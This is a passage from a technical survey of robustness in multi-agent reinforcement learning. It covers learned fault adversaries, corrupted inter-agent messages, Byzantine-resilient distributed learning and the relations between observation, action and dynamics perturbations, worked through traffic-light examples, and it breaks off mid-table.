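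MARTA adds two learners to the training. At each step, the Switcher decides whether an agent should fail and, if so, which one. The Adversary then chooses that agent's action, either at random or to do the most harm. The Switcher pays a cost $c$ for every fault, so it maximizes

$$-\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r_t+c\,\mathbf 1[\text{a fault at step }t]\big)\Big].$$

The Switcher benefits from a fault only if it lowers the team's expected return by more than the cost $c$. With $c=2$, the Switcher would leave light 2 alone on an empty road, where a fault lowers the return by 1, and disable it at rush hour, when a fault lowers the return by 6. As $c$ approaches zero, the Switcher can cause faults everywhere with almost no penalty, and the training becomes the usual preparation for a constant adversary. When a suitable cost is hard to choose, a second version of MARTA can be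 used, which limits the total number of faults in training and lets the Switcher track how many remain.

Mguni and colleagues prove that the game has a unique minimax value and that a form of Q-learning converges to it. They acknowledge that the proofs, which cover tables and linear features, do not extend directly to the deep networks used in the experiments.

In Traffic Junction, a grid where agents must cross intersections without colliding, the Switcher learned to trigger faults mostly at intersections, entrances and exits. Results from SimpleTag, a pursuit task, support choosing faults selectively, since triggering them at random during training gave much worse results than letting the Switcher choose. The table below shows how much MARTA raised the final return of two standard algorithms when agents malfunctioned.

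| Task | Gain over QMIX | Gain over VDN |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | 11.1% | 37.8% |
| SimpleTag | 21.4% | – |
| Level-Based Foraging | 44.6% | – |
| StarCraft, three marines | 114.9% | 116.7% |
| StarCraft, eight marines | 9.3% | – |

Team size probably explains much of the difference between the StarCraft results. A team of three has little redundancy, so one failure does more damage and preparing for it can help more. The figures come from only three random seeds and the best checkpoint of each run, so they are less certain than their decimal places imply.

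Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with the older defences M3DDPG and EIR-MAPPO. MADDPG with MARTA added outperformed M3DDPG in SimpleTag. MARTA and EIR-MAPPO did about equally well when the same agent malfunctioned with a constant probability in training and testing, but MARTA did better in all four tasks when any agent could fail at any step during the test.

This fits the two methods' assumptions. EIR-MAPPO assumes that one agent stays hostile for a whole episode, so faults that move between agents violate its model. The comparison therefore shows an advantage for MARTA against shifting malfunctions, but not against an adversary that controls one agent throughout and has studied the team. Mguni's group similarly distinguish strategic adversaries, which may deliberately mislead their teammates, from broken actuators.

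### Learning while the attacker is present

All these defences are trained in a simulator, where the designer controls the attacks. Sun and Wang study a team that has to learn while a real attacker is already inside it. A central controller plans the actions of all agents, but a fixed, unknown group of them can replace their assigned actions before these take effect. The controller observes its plan, the reward and the next state, but not which agents are compromised or which actions they carried out.

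The best defence depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose two traffic lights earn a reward of 1 if they choose the same phase and 0 otherwise, and an attacker controls light 2. If the attacker sees light 1's planned phase before acting, it can always choose the other one, so the team earns 0 whatever light 1 does. If the attacker can't see the current plan, light 1 can choose its phase by coin toss and the team earns 0.5 on average, though it would still earn 0 if light 1 were predictable. Sun and Wang prove more generally that some deterministic policy is optimal against an attacker who sees the plan, but that randomizing can be essential against one who doesn't.

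For the better-informed attacker, the problem becomes a robust decision problem of the kind used for changed dynamics. The uncertainty set for each state and plan contains every outcome distribution that the attacker can produce by replacing actions, and all mixtures of these distributions. This set is rectangular, which is realistic here, unlike in most cases, because the attacker can choose a different replacement for every state and plan.

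The controller doesn't know this set, however, and has to learn from whatever the attacker chooses to do. Sun and Wang measure *security regret*, the total over all episodes of how far each policy's worst-case return falls short of the best achievable one. They split it exactly into two parts:

$$\text{security regret}=\text{return regret}+D_K .$$

Return regret compares the best achievable worst-case return with the return the policies received against the attacker's actual behaviour over $K$ episodes. The response gap $D_K$ is the difference between the return they received and the return the same policies would have received against the worst possible attack.

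An attacker can make $D_K$ large without leaving evidence in the training data if it behaves normally while the controller learns. Suppose that in each of two cities, light 1 chooses between plans A and B, and an attacker controls light 2. Each plan earns 1 when the attacker behaves normally. The attacker could reduce the earnings of plan A to 0 in the first city and those of plan B to 0 in the second, but it never does so during learning, so the controller's data are identical in the two cities. A controller that chooses A in a share $q$ of episodes has an average security regret of $q$ in the first city and $1-q$ in the second. The regret is therefore at least one half in one of the cities, however long the learning lasts.

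Sun and Wang prove that this limit applies to every learning algorithm, even if the controller knows which agent is compromised. Identifying the attacker, as EIR-MAPPO's beliefs are meant to do, would therefore not be enough here. The controller would also need to know what the attacker can do.

An attacker that always does its worst gives away more information. In that case $D_K$ is zero, and Sun and Wang's algorithm has an expected security regret of at most order

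$$H^2S\sqrt{AK},$$

up to logarithmic factors, for episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ joint actions. The average regret per episode then shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, the expected value of $D_K$ comes on top.

The bound is far from practical. $A$ counts joint actions, so it again grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even for four lights with two actions each, ten states and ten steps per episode, the exact formula improves on the trivial bound of $HK$ only after more than 350 billion episodes. The algorithm must also solve a difficult optimization problem in every episode, and Sun and Wang assume a solver without showing that one can run in polynomial time.

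## Corrupted communication, in operation and in training

A hostile controller at light 2 can do harm without changing how it runs its own light. If it sends light 1 a false message that it has just released twelve cars, light 1 may stay green for an empty road.

The false count enters light 1's policy just as a false detector reading would, but it comes from another agent's program rather than from a measurement of the road. One sender can also reach many receivers. If light 2 broadcasts its false count, the other three lights all plan for the same twelve cars, so an attacker who has broken into one controller misleads three others. But receivers can sometimes compare reports from different senders, which isn't possible with a single dirty detector.

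Messages may also be corrupted in transit. If an attacker alters only the message from light 2 to light 1, lights 3 and 4 still receive the correct count and could in principle alert light 1. They can't do this if light 2 itself sends a false count, because they never receive the correct one.

### Noise, loss, delay and lies

*Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys how researchers model an unreliable channel. The table applies the main channel models to a message that reports eight released cars.

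| Corruption | What light 1 receives | Common model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | "Nine cars" | Random errors added to each message |
| Loss | Nothing | Each message disappears with a fixed probability |
| Jumble | The sum of all the lights' counts | Messages mix with a fixed probability |
| Delay | "Eight cars", some time later | A fixed or random number of steps between sending and receipt |
| Deliberate falsehood | Whatever count does the most harm | An attacker chooses the message |

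A lost message can mislead the receiver when silence normally means "no change". To save bandwidth, agents using TMC, a method from 2020, broadcast only when their message has changed by more than a threshold or a time limit has run out. Until then, receivers keep using the last message they received. If light 2's update from two cars to eight is lost, light 1 keeps planning for two. The time limit restricts how long this can last.

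The effect of a delay depends on the task. At 50 km/h, a car takes about 29 seconds to cover the 400 metres between two lights, so a count that arrives five seconds late is still useful if light 1 has the time light 2 sent it. If the count arrives 40 seconds late, the cars have already reached light 1. In DACOM, another method in the survey, each agent learns how long to wait for messages before it acts, and late actions reduce its reward.

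Malicious messages, unlike most noise and delay, need not follow a fixed distribution, and papers limit them in different ways. MA3C restricts how far an attacker can shift each message, while ADMAC lets the attacker replace a message with anything, but only with probability $p$. A defence that withstands small shifts may fail against a fabricated message.

### What it costs to distrust a message

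ADMAC's receivers estimate how reliable each message is. For every action, an agent adds up a preference based on its own history $h$ and one based on each message $m_j$, which it multiplies by a reliability weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1:

$$v=f_{\text{own}}(h)+\sum_j w_j\,f_{\text{message}}(o,m_j).$$

A softmax function then turns these totals into action probabilities. Suppose light 1's own history favours keeping the phase by 1 point, and a message from light 2 favours changing it by 2 points. With a weight of 1, meaning full trust in the message, light 1 changes phase with a probability of 73%. With a weight of 0.1, the probability is 31%, close to the 27% without any message. The filter therefore protects light 1 from a false message, but it also removes most of the benefit of a true one.

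*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) describes a defence in which one network detects suspicious messages and another tries to reconstruct their original content. This requires training on labelled examples of corrupted messages. Because an attacker can adapt to a fixed detector, the paper also models the interaction between attacker and defender as a zero-sum game and looks for an approximate equilibrium.

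Guaranteeing robustness to arbitrary false messages requires redundancy. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) introduced AME, which it calls the first certifiable defence against communication attacks in MARL. An AME agent computes an action from each of several subsets of the messages it receives, then combines these actions. The guarantee holds only if attackers control fewer than half of the agents.

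Suppose, for example, that light 1 receives messages from three other lights, one of which is corrupted, and must vote on whether to keep or change its phase. If each message produces one vote, two of the three votes come from intact messages, so the winning action always has at least one of those votes. If each pair of messages produces one vote, the corrupted message is in two of the three pairs and can decide the outcome. With nine messages, two of them corrupted, voting by pairs is safe because 21 of the 36 pairs contain only intact messages, but voting by triples is not, because only 35 of the 84 triples do.

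Smaller subsets of messages are safer but contain less information. If three honest lights each report four approaching cars, the total of twelve would justify a longer green phase, but four alone might not. A light that processes the messages one at a time might therefore not extend the phase when it should.

Voting doesn't help when only one agent has the information. If no other agent can observe the cars that light 2 releases, light 1 must either trust light 2's report or rely on its own detectors. False messages can't mislead a team that ignores all messages, but the team loses all the benefits of communication, and that loss may be enough to satisfy an attacker.

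### Breaking the contact between teammates

Agents can also coordinate without messages, by watching each other. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) attack this form of coordination in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their framework, IBAL, reduces the influence that one part of the team has on the other, whereas Wolfpack targets the team's expected return.

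IBAL measures influence by mutual information $I$, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two groups of agents $G_1$ and $G_2$ with joint history $\tau_t$, it is

$$I\big(o^{G_1}_{t+1},a^{G_1}_t;\,a^{G_2}_t\mid\tau_t\big)=I\big(o^{G_1}_{t+1};\,a^{G_2}_t\mid a^{G_1}_t,\tau_t\big)+I\big(a^{G_1}_t;\,a^{G_2}_t\mid\tau_t\big).$$

The first term on the right is large if $G_1$'s next observations reveal a lot about what $G_2$ did. The second is large if the groups coordinate their actions closely. IBAL attacks the two terms separately during training:

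1. At the start of an episode, it draws a random group $G_1$ of at most $K$ agents, never more than half the team. The others form $G_2$.
2. At every step, it sets to zero those parts of each agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group.
3. The agents choose their actions from what is left.
4. With probability $P_{\text{act}}$, it replaces $G_1$'s actions with the ones that have the least mutual information with $G_2$'s. In the StarCraft battles that Lee and colleagues analysed, these were retreats.
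5. The team learns from the result with an ordinary algorithm such as QMIX. Once its success rate reaches 80%, IBAL raises the upper limit on $P_{\text{act}}$ by a tenth.

The tests used six StarCraft scenarios and five random seeds. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over the scenarios. The last column is for tests with no attacker, in which the experimenters disabled one randomly chosen unit.

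| Training method | No attack | Gradient attack on observations | Wolfpack attack | Interaction-breaking attack | One unit missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no defence | 97 | 74 | 40 | 6 | 25 |
| Gradient attacks | 97 | 97 | 61 | 9 | 33 |
| WALL | 98 | 89 | 92 | 14 | 38 |
| IBAL | 99 | 93 | 86 | 86 | 80 |

Each of the three defences did best against the attack it had trained with, so IBAL's 86% in the interaction-breaking column is partly due to its training. Its other results are more impressive, especially with a missing unit, which none of the methods had trained for. When the attack drove away the team's healing unit, wounded IBAL agents followed the healer, got healed and returned to the battle.

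The attack columns don't show which attack is most efficient, because the budgets differ. During testing, IBAL sets $P_{\text{act}}$ to $1/K$, so in the three scenarios with $K=1$ it replaces the target's action at every step, as well as hiding teammates from each other. Wolfpack attacks last only a few steps.

The result with a missing unit may also have a simple explanation, because setting a teammate's data to zero, as the attack does, probably gives the policy much the same input as removing that teammate. Training with hidden teammates would then prepare agents for missing ones without making them robust in general. In the smallest battle, with three marines on each side, IBAL won only 25% of the time when one of its marines was missing.

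Training with zeros also worked better than training with other errors in the same parts of the observations. With eight marines, standard IBAL, which uses zeros, won 88.4% of its battles, compared with 78.1% for a version trained with random noise and 38.5% for one trained with gradient-based errors. The paper labels this a test with a missing unit, but the figures for standard IBAL match those it reports for the interaction-breaking attack.

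None of these teams exchanged explicit messages. Hiding a teammate resembles a lost connection more than false information, so the results are not evidence that IBAL's agents could cope with forged messages.

### One extreme report among four

IBAL trains the whole team centrally, with access to every agent's data. Some teams can't do this, for example because the robots belong to companies that keep their costs private. Their agents can instead train by exchanging estimates with neighbours, but then a false message can change what they learn.

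In distributed Q-learning, each agent $i$ observes the state $x$, the joint action $u$ and its own cost $c^i$. It keeps an estimate $Q^i(x,u)$ of the discounted future cost, averaged over the team. After each step it updates the estimate:

$$Q^i\leftarrow Q^i-\beta\sum_j\big(Q^i-Q^j\big)+\alpha\Big(c^i+\gamma\min_{u'}Q^i(x',u')-Q^i\Big).$$

The $\beta$ term pulls the estimate towards those of the neighbours $j$, and the $\alpha$ term pulls it towards the agent's own experience.

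A single extreme report can ruin such an exchange. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 100 is 26.5. A *trimmed mean* drops the lowest and highest reports before averaging, which gives 2.5. If the honest reports are 1, 2 and 3, an attacker who controls the fourth can only move the result between 1.5 and 2.5.

However, the average of the honest agents' values is 2, so the attacker can still cause an error of up to 0.5. Trimming can also cause errors when nobody lies. If honest agents send 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average is 4 but the trimmed mean is still 2.5.

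Trimming can also make the exchange one-sided. Suppose agents A and B have estimates of 0 and 10. If both move towards each other at the same rate, they meet at 5. If A discards B's estimate while B accepts A's, they agree on 0. Trimming methods therefore generally guarantee only that the estimates come close to the right values, and a small error can make an agent prefer the wrong action.

### Comparing copies of the same message

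To remove these errors, Lee and Panagou (2026) assume a weaker attacker in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*. All agents are honest, and the attacker can only alter or drop messages on up to $F$ links in each communication round, though it may choose different links each round.

Each agent sends its estimate to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. The receivers compare the copies and use an estimate only if at least $3F+1$ copies agree. In the first round, $F$ attacked links can give a false value to the agents at both ends, $2F$ in total, and these agents honestly pass it on. The attacker can falsify another $F$ copies in the second round, so a false value has at most $3F$ copies and never reaches the threshold. A true value reaches it if it travels along at least $6F+1$ separate paths, because the attacker can corrupt at most $3F$ of them.

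The network must satisfy $(6F+1,0)$-redundancy, which requires any two agents to have either at least $6F+1$ separate paths of one or two links between them or no such paths. The pairs with enough paths must also connect the whole team. Excluding numbers in between keeps the exchange symmetric, since an attacker could otherwise make agent A accept agent B's estimate while B rejects A's.

Under this condition, the agents' estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal values. As in ordinary Q-learning, the agents must try every joint action in every state infinitely often.

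Lee and Panagou simulated ten robots that had to complete six tasks in sequence, with a pair of robots chosen for each task to keep costs low. In every round, an attacker replaced the values on one random link with 10,000. The new method found the best pair for all six tasks, while an older method that filters out extreme values found it for only two. The filter should always discard a value as extreme as 10,000, so the older method's errors probably came mostly from discarding uncorrupted values. The test covers only one set of costs, and the paper doesn't report how much more the wrong pairs cost.

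*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach to actor-critic methods. Each agent trains its own actor, a critic and a model of the team's average reward. It exchanges the parameters of the critic and the reward model with other agents and averages those that pass the comparison of copies. The requirements are much milder, partly because the attacker is weaker. $F$ now limits the total number of altered transmissions across both rounds, and each altered transmission adds at most one false copy.

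| With $F=1$ | Q-learning | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's limit per time step | One link in each of two rounds, in both directions | One transmission over both rounds |
| Matching copies needed | 4 | 2 |
| Separate paths needed | 7 | 3 |
| Smallest possible team | 8 agents | 4 agents |
| Links in the ten-agent tests | 42 of 45 possible | 24 of 45 possible |
| What the agents learn | The optimal values | The same limits as without an attack |

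Four traffic lights are too few for the Q-learning method, but they could use the actor-critic method if every light had a link to every other. Light 1 would then receive three copies of light 2's parameters, one directly, one through light 3 and one through light 4. If one transmission were altered, the other two copies would still match.

The difference in the last row of the table is important. If the critic and the reward model are linear in known features, their parameters converge to the same values as without an attack, and the actors converge to a stable point of the attack-free learning process. "Fully resilient" here means that the attack does no lasting damage to the learning, which may still end in a mediocre joint policy.

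In a simulation where ten agents had to form a circle, the actor-critic method under attack earned about the same reward as an ordinary method with no attack, for both $F=1$ and $F=2$. A trimmed mean and a more elaborate defence did worse. The agents used small neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Both methods require a lot of communication, because every agent passes on everything it receives from its neighbours. With neural networks, this means forwarding whole sets of parameters. The experiments don't compare the methods with digital signatures, which would also let receivers detect altered messages, though not recover dropped ones.

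### Honest links and dishonest agents

Neither method protects against an agent that lies about its own estimate. Comparing copies only verifies that a message arrived as sent, so if light 2 sends the same false value to everyone, the copies agree and the other lights accept it. A hostile agent can also behave exactly like an honest one with different private costs, so checking its messages alone cannot expose it. Lee and Panagou cite an earlier proof that exact learning is generally impossible if the agents themselves may be Byzantine. Trimming still helps in that case because it limits the damage without assuming that all agents are honest.

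Learning correctly despite corrupted reports also doesn't prepare the finished team for a malicious teammate. The actor-critic theorem guarantees the same limits as training without an attack, and policies trained without an attack can be fragile, as undefended QMIX was in the StarCraft tests. If an intruder takes over light 2 after training, the other lights face a hostile partner for the first time, even if they carefully checked each other's parameters during training. WALL and IBAL do prepare agents for disrupted teammates, but their training relies on accurate data about the actions and rewards.

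## How far one kind of perturbation can be rewritten as another

Most of the defences described so far protect one part of the decision loop. Separate defences would be unnecessary if all perturbations were forms of the same problem. There is a good argument that they are, because every perturbation does harm through its effect on what happens next. A false car count does harm only if it changes what the traffic light does, and a broken relay does harm only because it changes how the traffic moves.

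Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, treat attacks on a single agent's observations or actions as changes to its policy, and conclude that an agent robust to policy changes is robust to both. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a broader attacker that can alter the state, observation, action and reward in turn within each time step. If the victim's policy is fixed, choosing these changes is a single ordinary decision problem, which the attacker can solve with standard planning or reinforcement learning.

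An attacker can treat the different kinds of perturbation as one, but whether a defender can depends on how much is lost when one kind is rewritten as another.

### From a false report to a changed action

Take a team of memoryless agents, and let $\chi(\rho\mid s)$ be the probability that they receive the reports $\rho=(\rho^1,\dots,\rho^n)$ when the true state is $s$. Averaging the agents' policies over the reports gives the probability of each joint action in that state:

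$$\tilde\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)=\sum_{\rho}\chi(\rho\mid s)\prod_i\pi^i(a^i\mid\rho^i).$$

Suppose light 1 keeps its phase with a probability of 90% if the detector reports eight cars and 30% if it reports five. If eight cars are waiting and the detector reports five cars half of the time and eight the other half, light 1 keeps its phase with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. A light with a perfect detector that kept its phase 60% of the time in this state would produce the same traffic. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) merge a fixed policy and a fixed adversary in this way to calculate the value of an agent under attack.

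Han and colleagues take the same average in the attacker's learning problem described earlier. For a report $\rho$, the attacker's expected reward is $-\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a\mid\rho)\,r(s,\mathbf a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a\mid\rho)\,p(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)$. The same formulas apply to a corrupted message, because it is just another input to the receiver's policy. If the agents have memory, $s$ must also include past reports, because earlier false reports can still influence their decisions.

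This rewriting makes attacks easier to find. In an Atari game, a false observation is a whole image, but the policy outputs at most 18 action probabilities. Sun and colleagues' attack therefore has a "director" that learns which way to push these probabilities and an "actor" that searches for a false image that pushes them that way. ATSA's adversary, described above, divides its work similarly.

### From a replaced action to changed dynamics

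Now let the agents choose $\mathbf a$, and let $q(\tilde{\mathbf a}\mid s,\mathbf a)$ be the probability that the environment executes $\tilde{\mathbf a}$ instead. From the agents' side, the environment then has a new kernel and a new reward function:

$$P'(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{\tilde{\mathbf a}}q(\tilde{\mathbf a}\mid s,\mathbf a)\,P(s'\mid s,\tilde{\mathbf a}),\qquad r'(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{\tilde{\mathbf a}}q(\tilde{\mathbf a}\mid s,\mathbf a)\,r(s,\tilde{\mathbf a}).$$

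For example, suppose that changing phase clears a queue with a probability of 80% and keeping the phase clears it with a probability of 20%. If a worn relay fails to carry out 5% of commands to change, a command to change clears the queue with a probability of 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%. The reward also changes, because a light that loses a point for every change of phase now loses an average of only 0.95 points per command.

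*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) studies a single agent whose action an adversary replaces with probability $\alpha$, and shows that this is a special case of planning for uncertain dynamics and rewards. Read literally, the paper's formula lets the adversary pick the worst transition kernel and the worst reward function separately, but one replacement determines both. Suppose one replacement loses the agent 5 points now and nothing later, and another loses it nothing now and 10 points later. An adversary choosing between them can cause a loss of at most 10, while picking the kernel and reward separately would give a loss of 15. The rewriting is therefore exact only if the kernel and the reward change together.

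Li and colleagues use both kinds of rewriting in their model of a hostile teammate. When the loyal agents evaluate their intended actions, the model treats the attacker's replacement of an action as part of the transition. For the attacker's decisions and for policy gradients, it treats the replacement as part of a mixed policy. Each version has its own value function.

Conversely, one can sometimes rewrite changed dynamics as changed actions. If a robot becomes 20% heavier, the extra mass has the same effect, ignoring friction, as reducing the force applied to it by about 17%. This works only if some available action could have produced the new outcome under the original dynamics. For example, no choice of phase at a traffic light has the same effect as a fallen tree on the road.

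### When the adversary does not adapt

As mentioned earlier, a team whose adversary never changes its policy faces an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Han and colleagues prove this by putting the adversary's probabilities in place of the observation function:

$$O(\rho\mid s)=\chi(\rho\mid s).$$

Sensor noise with a fixed distribution fits this description. The team may still need memory, because partially observable problems typically require policies that use the history, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out for single agents.

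Han and colleagues prove that the team faces an ordinary Markov game if the fixed adversary also uses a bijective mapping, so that no two states share a report. The reports are then new names for the states, and the renamed game has the same rewards and transition probabilities as the original. Their proof uses one mapping for the whole team, but the argument also works if each agent has its own mapping, since each agent only needs to interpret its own reports.

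Both propositions concern a team that can train under the false reports. They give no guarantee for a team that has trained without them. In Han's two-state game, where the agents should choose the same action in $s_1$ and different actions in $s_2$, a team trained on correct reports earns 0 if an adversary always swaps the two state names. A team trained under the swap learns to choose different actions when the report is "$s_1$" and the same action when it is "$s_2$". It earns 100 under the swap but 0 when the reports are correct.

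The 2021 paper uses the fixed case as half of a training method, which alternates between training an adversary against a fixed agent and training the agent against a fixed adversary. In the two-state game, training would never settle if each side fully adapted to the other in every round. The memoryless team would learn to interpret swapped reports, the adversary would stop swapping them, the team would go back to trusting the reports, and the adversary would start swapping them again. Real algorithms take smaller steps, so they may avoid this cycle, but solving the two halves separately doesn't solve the whole problem.

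### Actions that no false report can trigger

Sun and colleagues' common description has a restriction built into it. For an observation attacker with budget $\epsilon$, the set of policies it can create from $\pi$ is

$$\big\{\pi_h:\ \pi_h(\cdot\mid s)=\pi(\cdot\mid h(s))\ \text{for every}\ s\big\},$$

where $h$ is any rule whose report $h(s)$ stays within $\epsilon$ of the true state. The attacker can therefore trigger only what the agent would do anyway at some admissible false observation.

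Suppose light 1's policy keeps every green phase going for at least five seconds, whatever its detectors report. Someone who falsifies the detectors can't cause a shorter green phase, but an intruder who controls the signal hardware can.

However, an observation attacker can sometimes do more than an action attacker. If light 1 changes phase exactly when it reads eight or more cars, reporting seven instead of eight is certain to change its action. An attacker who can replace only 5% of the light's actions can't guarantee that change. In general, neither attacker can induce every policy that the other can.

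Robustness to policy changes therefore covers both attacks only if the team prepares for a set of changes that includes every one either attacker could cause. That set may include many changes that an observation attacker could not cause, and the team then gives up performance to guard against them even if nobody can reach its hardware.

### Why changed kernels don't cover false observations

Training for changed dynamics does not automatically protect a team from false observations, even though a false report can change the action and, through it, the next state. For one fixed policy, there is a transition kernel that reproduces the effect of the false reports. But that kernel changes whenever the team changes its policy, whereas the designer of a robust Markov game fixes the uncertainty set before looking for a policy. The policies of Shi and colleagues also take the true state as input,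 which a team with falsified observations does not have.

The difficulty remains whichever rectangular uncertainty set is chosen. With such a set, a team that shares one reward and sees the true state can choose its best robust joint action separately in each state, and the resulting policy is best from every starting state. Under false observations, Han's two-state game has no memoryless policy that is best from both states. So no rectangular set of kernels and rewards can give every memoryless policy in that game the same worst-case value it has under false observations.

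McMahan and colleagues find a similar divide in computational difficulty. For a single agent, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general if the attacker can falsify observations, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Without observation attacks, an efficient algorithm can find an optimal memoryless defence, even if the attacker can alter states, actions and rewards.

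The attacker's problem is much easier, because its size grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, observations, actions and possible rewards. But this result also assumes a single victim. In a team, the problem includes joint observations and joint actions. Four lights with 20 possible readings each have 160,000 joint observations.

Two of McMahan's attacks show why it matters whether the state or only the report is wrong. Suppose eight cars are waiting. An observation attack makes the detector report five, while a state attack removes three cars from the road. Light 1 receives the same reading in both cases and chooses its action with the same probabilities, but its action is applied with eight cars waiting after the observation attack and five after the state attack.

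### One hostile agent in many states

Tessler and colleagues describe their uncertainty set for replaced actions as rectangular. A rectangular set suits faults that can occur anew at every step. It is less suitable for a malicious agent that stays in the team, because the agent's identity links what can go wrong in one state with what can go wrong in another.

If the team knew which agent was hostile, a rectangular set could still fit, since that agent can behave differently in every state. But in Li's model, the hostile agent keeps its type for the whole episode, and the others don't know which agent it is. A rectangular set that covers every agent that might be hostile also contains cases in which light 2 is hostile in one state and light 3 in the next.

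In an example task with two steps, light 1 needs light 2's help in the first and light 3's help in the second. In each step, light 1 can either cooperate, which earns 1 if the other light helps and 0 if it doesn't, or act alone, which earns 0.4.

| Plan | Nobody hostile | One light hostile throughout, worst case | Rectangular set, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both steps | 2 | 1 | 0 |
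| Cooperate once | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Act alone in both steps | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If at most one light is hostile, cooperating in both steps gives the best guarantee. A planner that uses the rectangular set would act alone, because it would prepare for both lights to turn hostile, one after the other. It would also gain nothing from identifying the attacker. If light 2 attacks in the first step, light 3 cannot be hostile, but the rectangular set still allows light 3 to attack in the second.

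### Equal budgets, unequal harm

Rewriting one perturbation as another doesn't carry its budget over, because, as noted earlier, budgets for different kinds of perturbation have different units.

The same observation error can harm two policies by very different amounts. Suppose an error of two cars raises one traffic light's preference for changing phase over keeping it from −0.2 to 0.2, and another light's from −2 to 2. If a softmax function turns these preferences into probabilities, the first light's chance of changing phase rises from 45% to 55%, and the second's from 12% to 88%. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses a factor of 1/4 for softmax policies in its robustness bounds. With two actions, this is the maximum rate at which the probability can change with the preference, so a shift of 0.4 can change the probability by at most 10 percentage points.

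Zhang and colleagues connect such changes to the loss of return. For a single agent they prove that

$$\max_s\big\{V_\pi(s)-\bar V_\pi(s)\big\}\le 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\ \max_{s,\hat s}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

where $\hat s$ is any admissible report in state $s$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total-variation distance. The loss is therefore small if no admissible report changes the action probabilities much. As a guarantee, though, the bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of the distance is 19,802, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound gives new information only if false reports change the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. It is more useful as a reason to penalize such changes in training,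 which is how Zhang and colleagues apply it.

The budgets for replaced actions and changed kernels can be compared directly. Replacing a joint action with probability $\alpha$ moves the distribution over next states by at most $\alpha$ in total-variation distance, so a total-variation set of radius $\alpha$ contains every kernel that the replacement can produce. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) describes the two models as closely related. But the set also contains kernels with outcomes that no action could cause.

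Joint actions X and Y from the earlier traffic example show how much this can matter. Under the nominal model, X was worth 8.2 and Y 8.0, and both had the same immediate reward. Suppose they are the only joint actions available and the values of the next states are unchanged.

| Worst case | Value of X | Value of Y | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 8.2 | 8.0 | X |
| 15% chance of a replaced joint action | 8.17 | 8.0 | X |
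| 15% of the transition probability moved | 6.7 | 6.8 | Y |

An attacker that changes actions can do a little harm by turning X into Y, but gains nothing by turning Y into X. An adversary that controls the transition kernel can jam the roads after either action. With the same budget of 0.15, the best action differs between the two models.

Even two perturbations of the same action can require different policies. Besides random replacement, Tessler and colleagues study an adversary that blends its own action $\bar a$ into the agent's action $a$, so that the environment executes $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$. They prove that a deterministic policy is always enough against random replacement, but the agent may need to randomize against blending.

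Suppose a robot can apply any force between −1 and 1 and earns the absolute value of the executed force, with $\alpha = 0.5$. If it always chooses 1, it earns at least 0.5 on average under random replacement, but under blending the adversary can choose −1, and the robot earns 0. If the robot chooses 1 or −1 by coin toss, it earns 0.5 on average whatever force the adversary blends in.

### How scope changes a budget

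In a team, a budget for each agent leaves open how often the whole team is disturbed. If each of ten agents independently has a 10% chance of a replaced action, the probability that at least one action is replaced in a given step is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65.$$

About 65% of steps thus contain at least one replaced action, although each agent's actions are intact 90% of the time. A total-variation set that is certain to cover these faults needs a radius of 0.65, not 0.1. Similarly, if false observations shift each agent's action probabilities by 10 percentage points, the distribution over joint actions can shift by up to 65 points.

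The 65% figure also depends on the faults being independent. The table compares three fault patterns that each affect a given agent in 10% of steps and replace one action per step on average.

| Pattern of faults among ten agents | Steps with at least one replaced action | Steps with at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 26% |
| All ten agents at once | 10% | 10% |
| One agent per step, in rotation | 100% | 0% |

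Rotating faults are worst for a team that fails if any agent makes a mistake. A team that can compensate for one mistake but not two handles rotating faults perfectly and does worst with independent ones. A budget of "10% per agent" therefore does not determine which of these problems the designer has to solve.

### Three perturbations, three best policies

A small invented game illustrates the combined effect of these differences. Two agents observe a state that is A or B with equal probability. Each then plays A, B or "safe". Both earn 1 if both actions match the state, 0.4 if either agent plays safe, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the worst-case value of three policies under different perturbations. An observation attacker can report either state to either agent, and a malicious teammate can play anything.

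| Policy | Undisturbed | State probabilities shift by 0.2 | Falsified observations | Malicious teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the observation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always play A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
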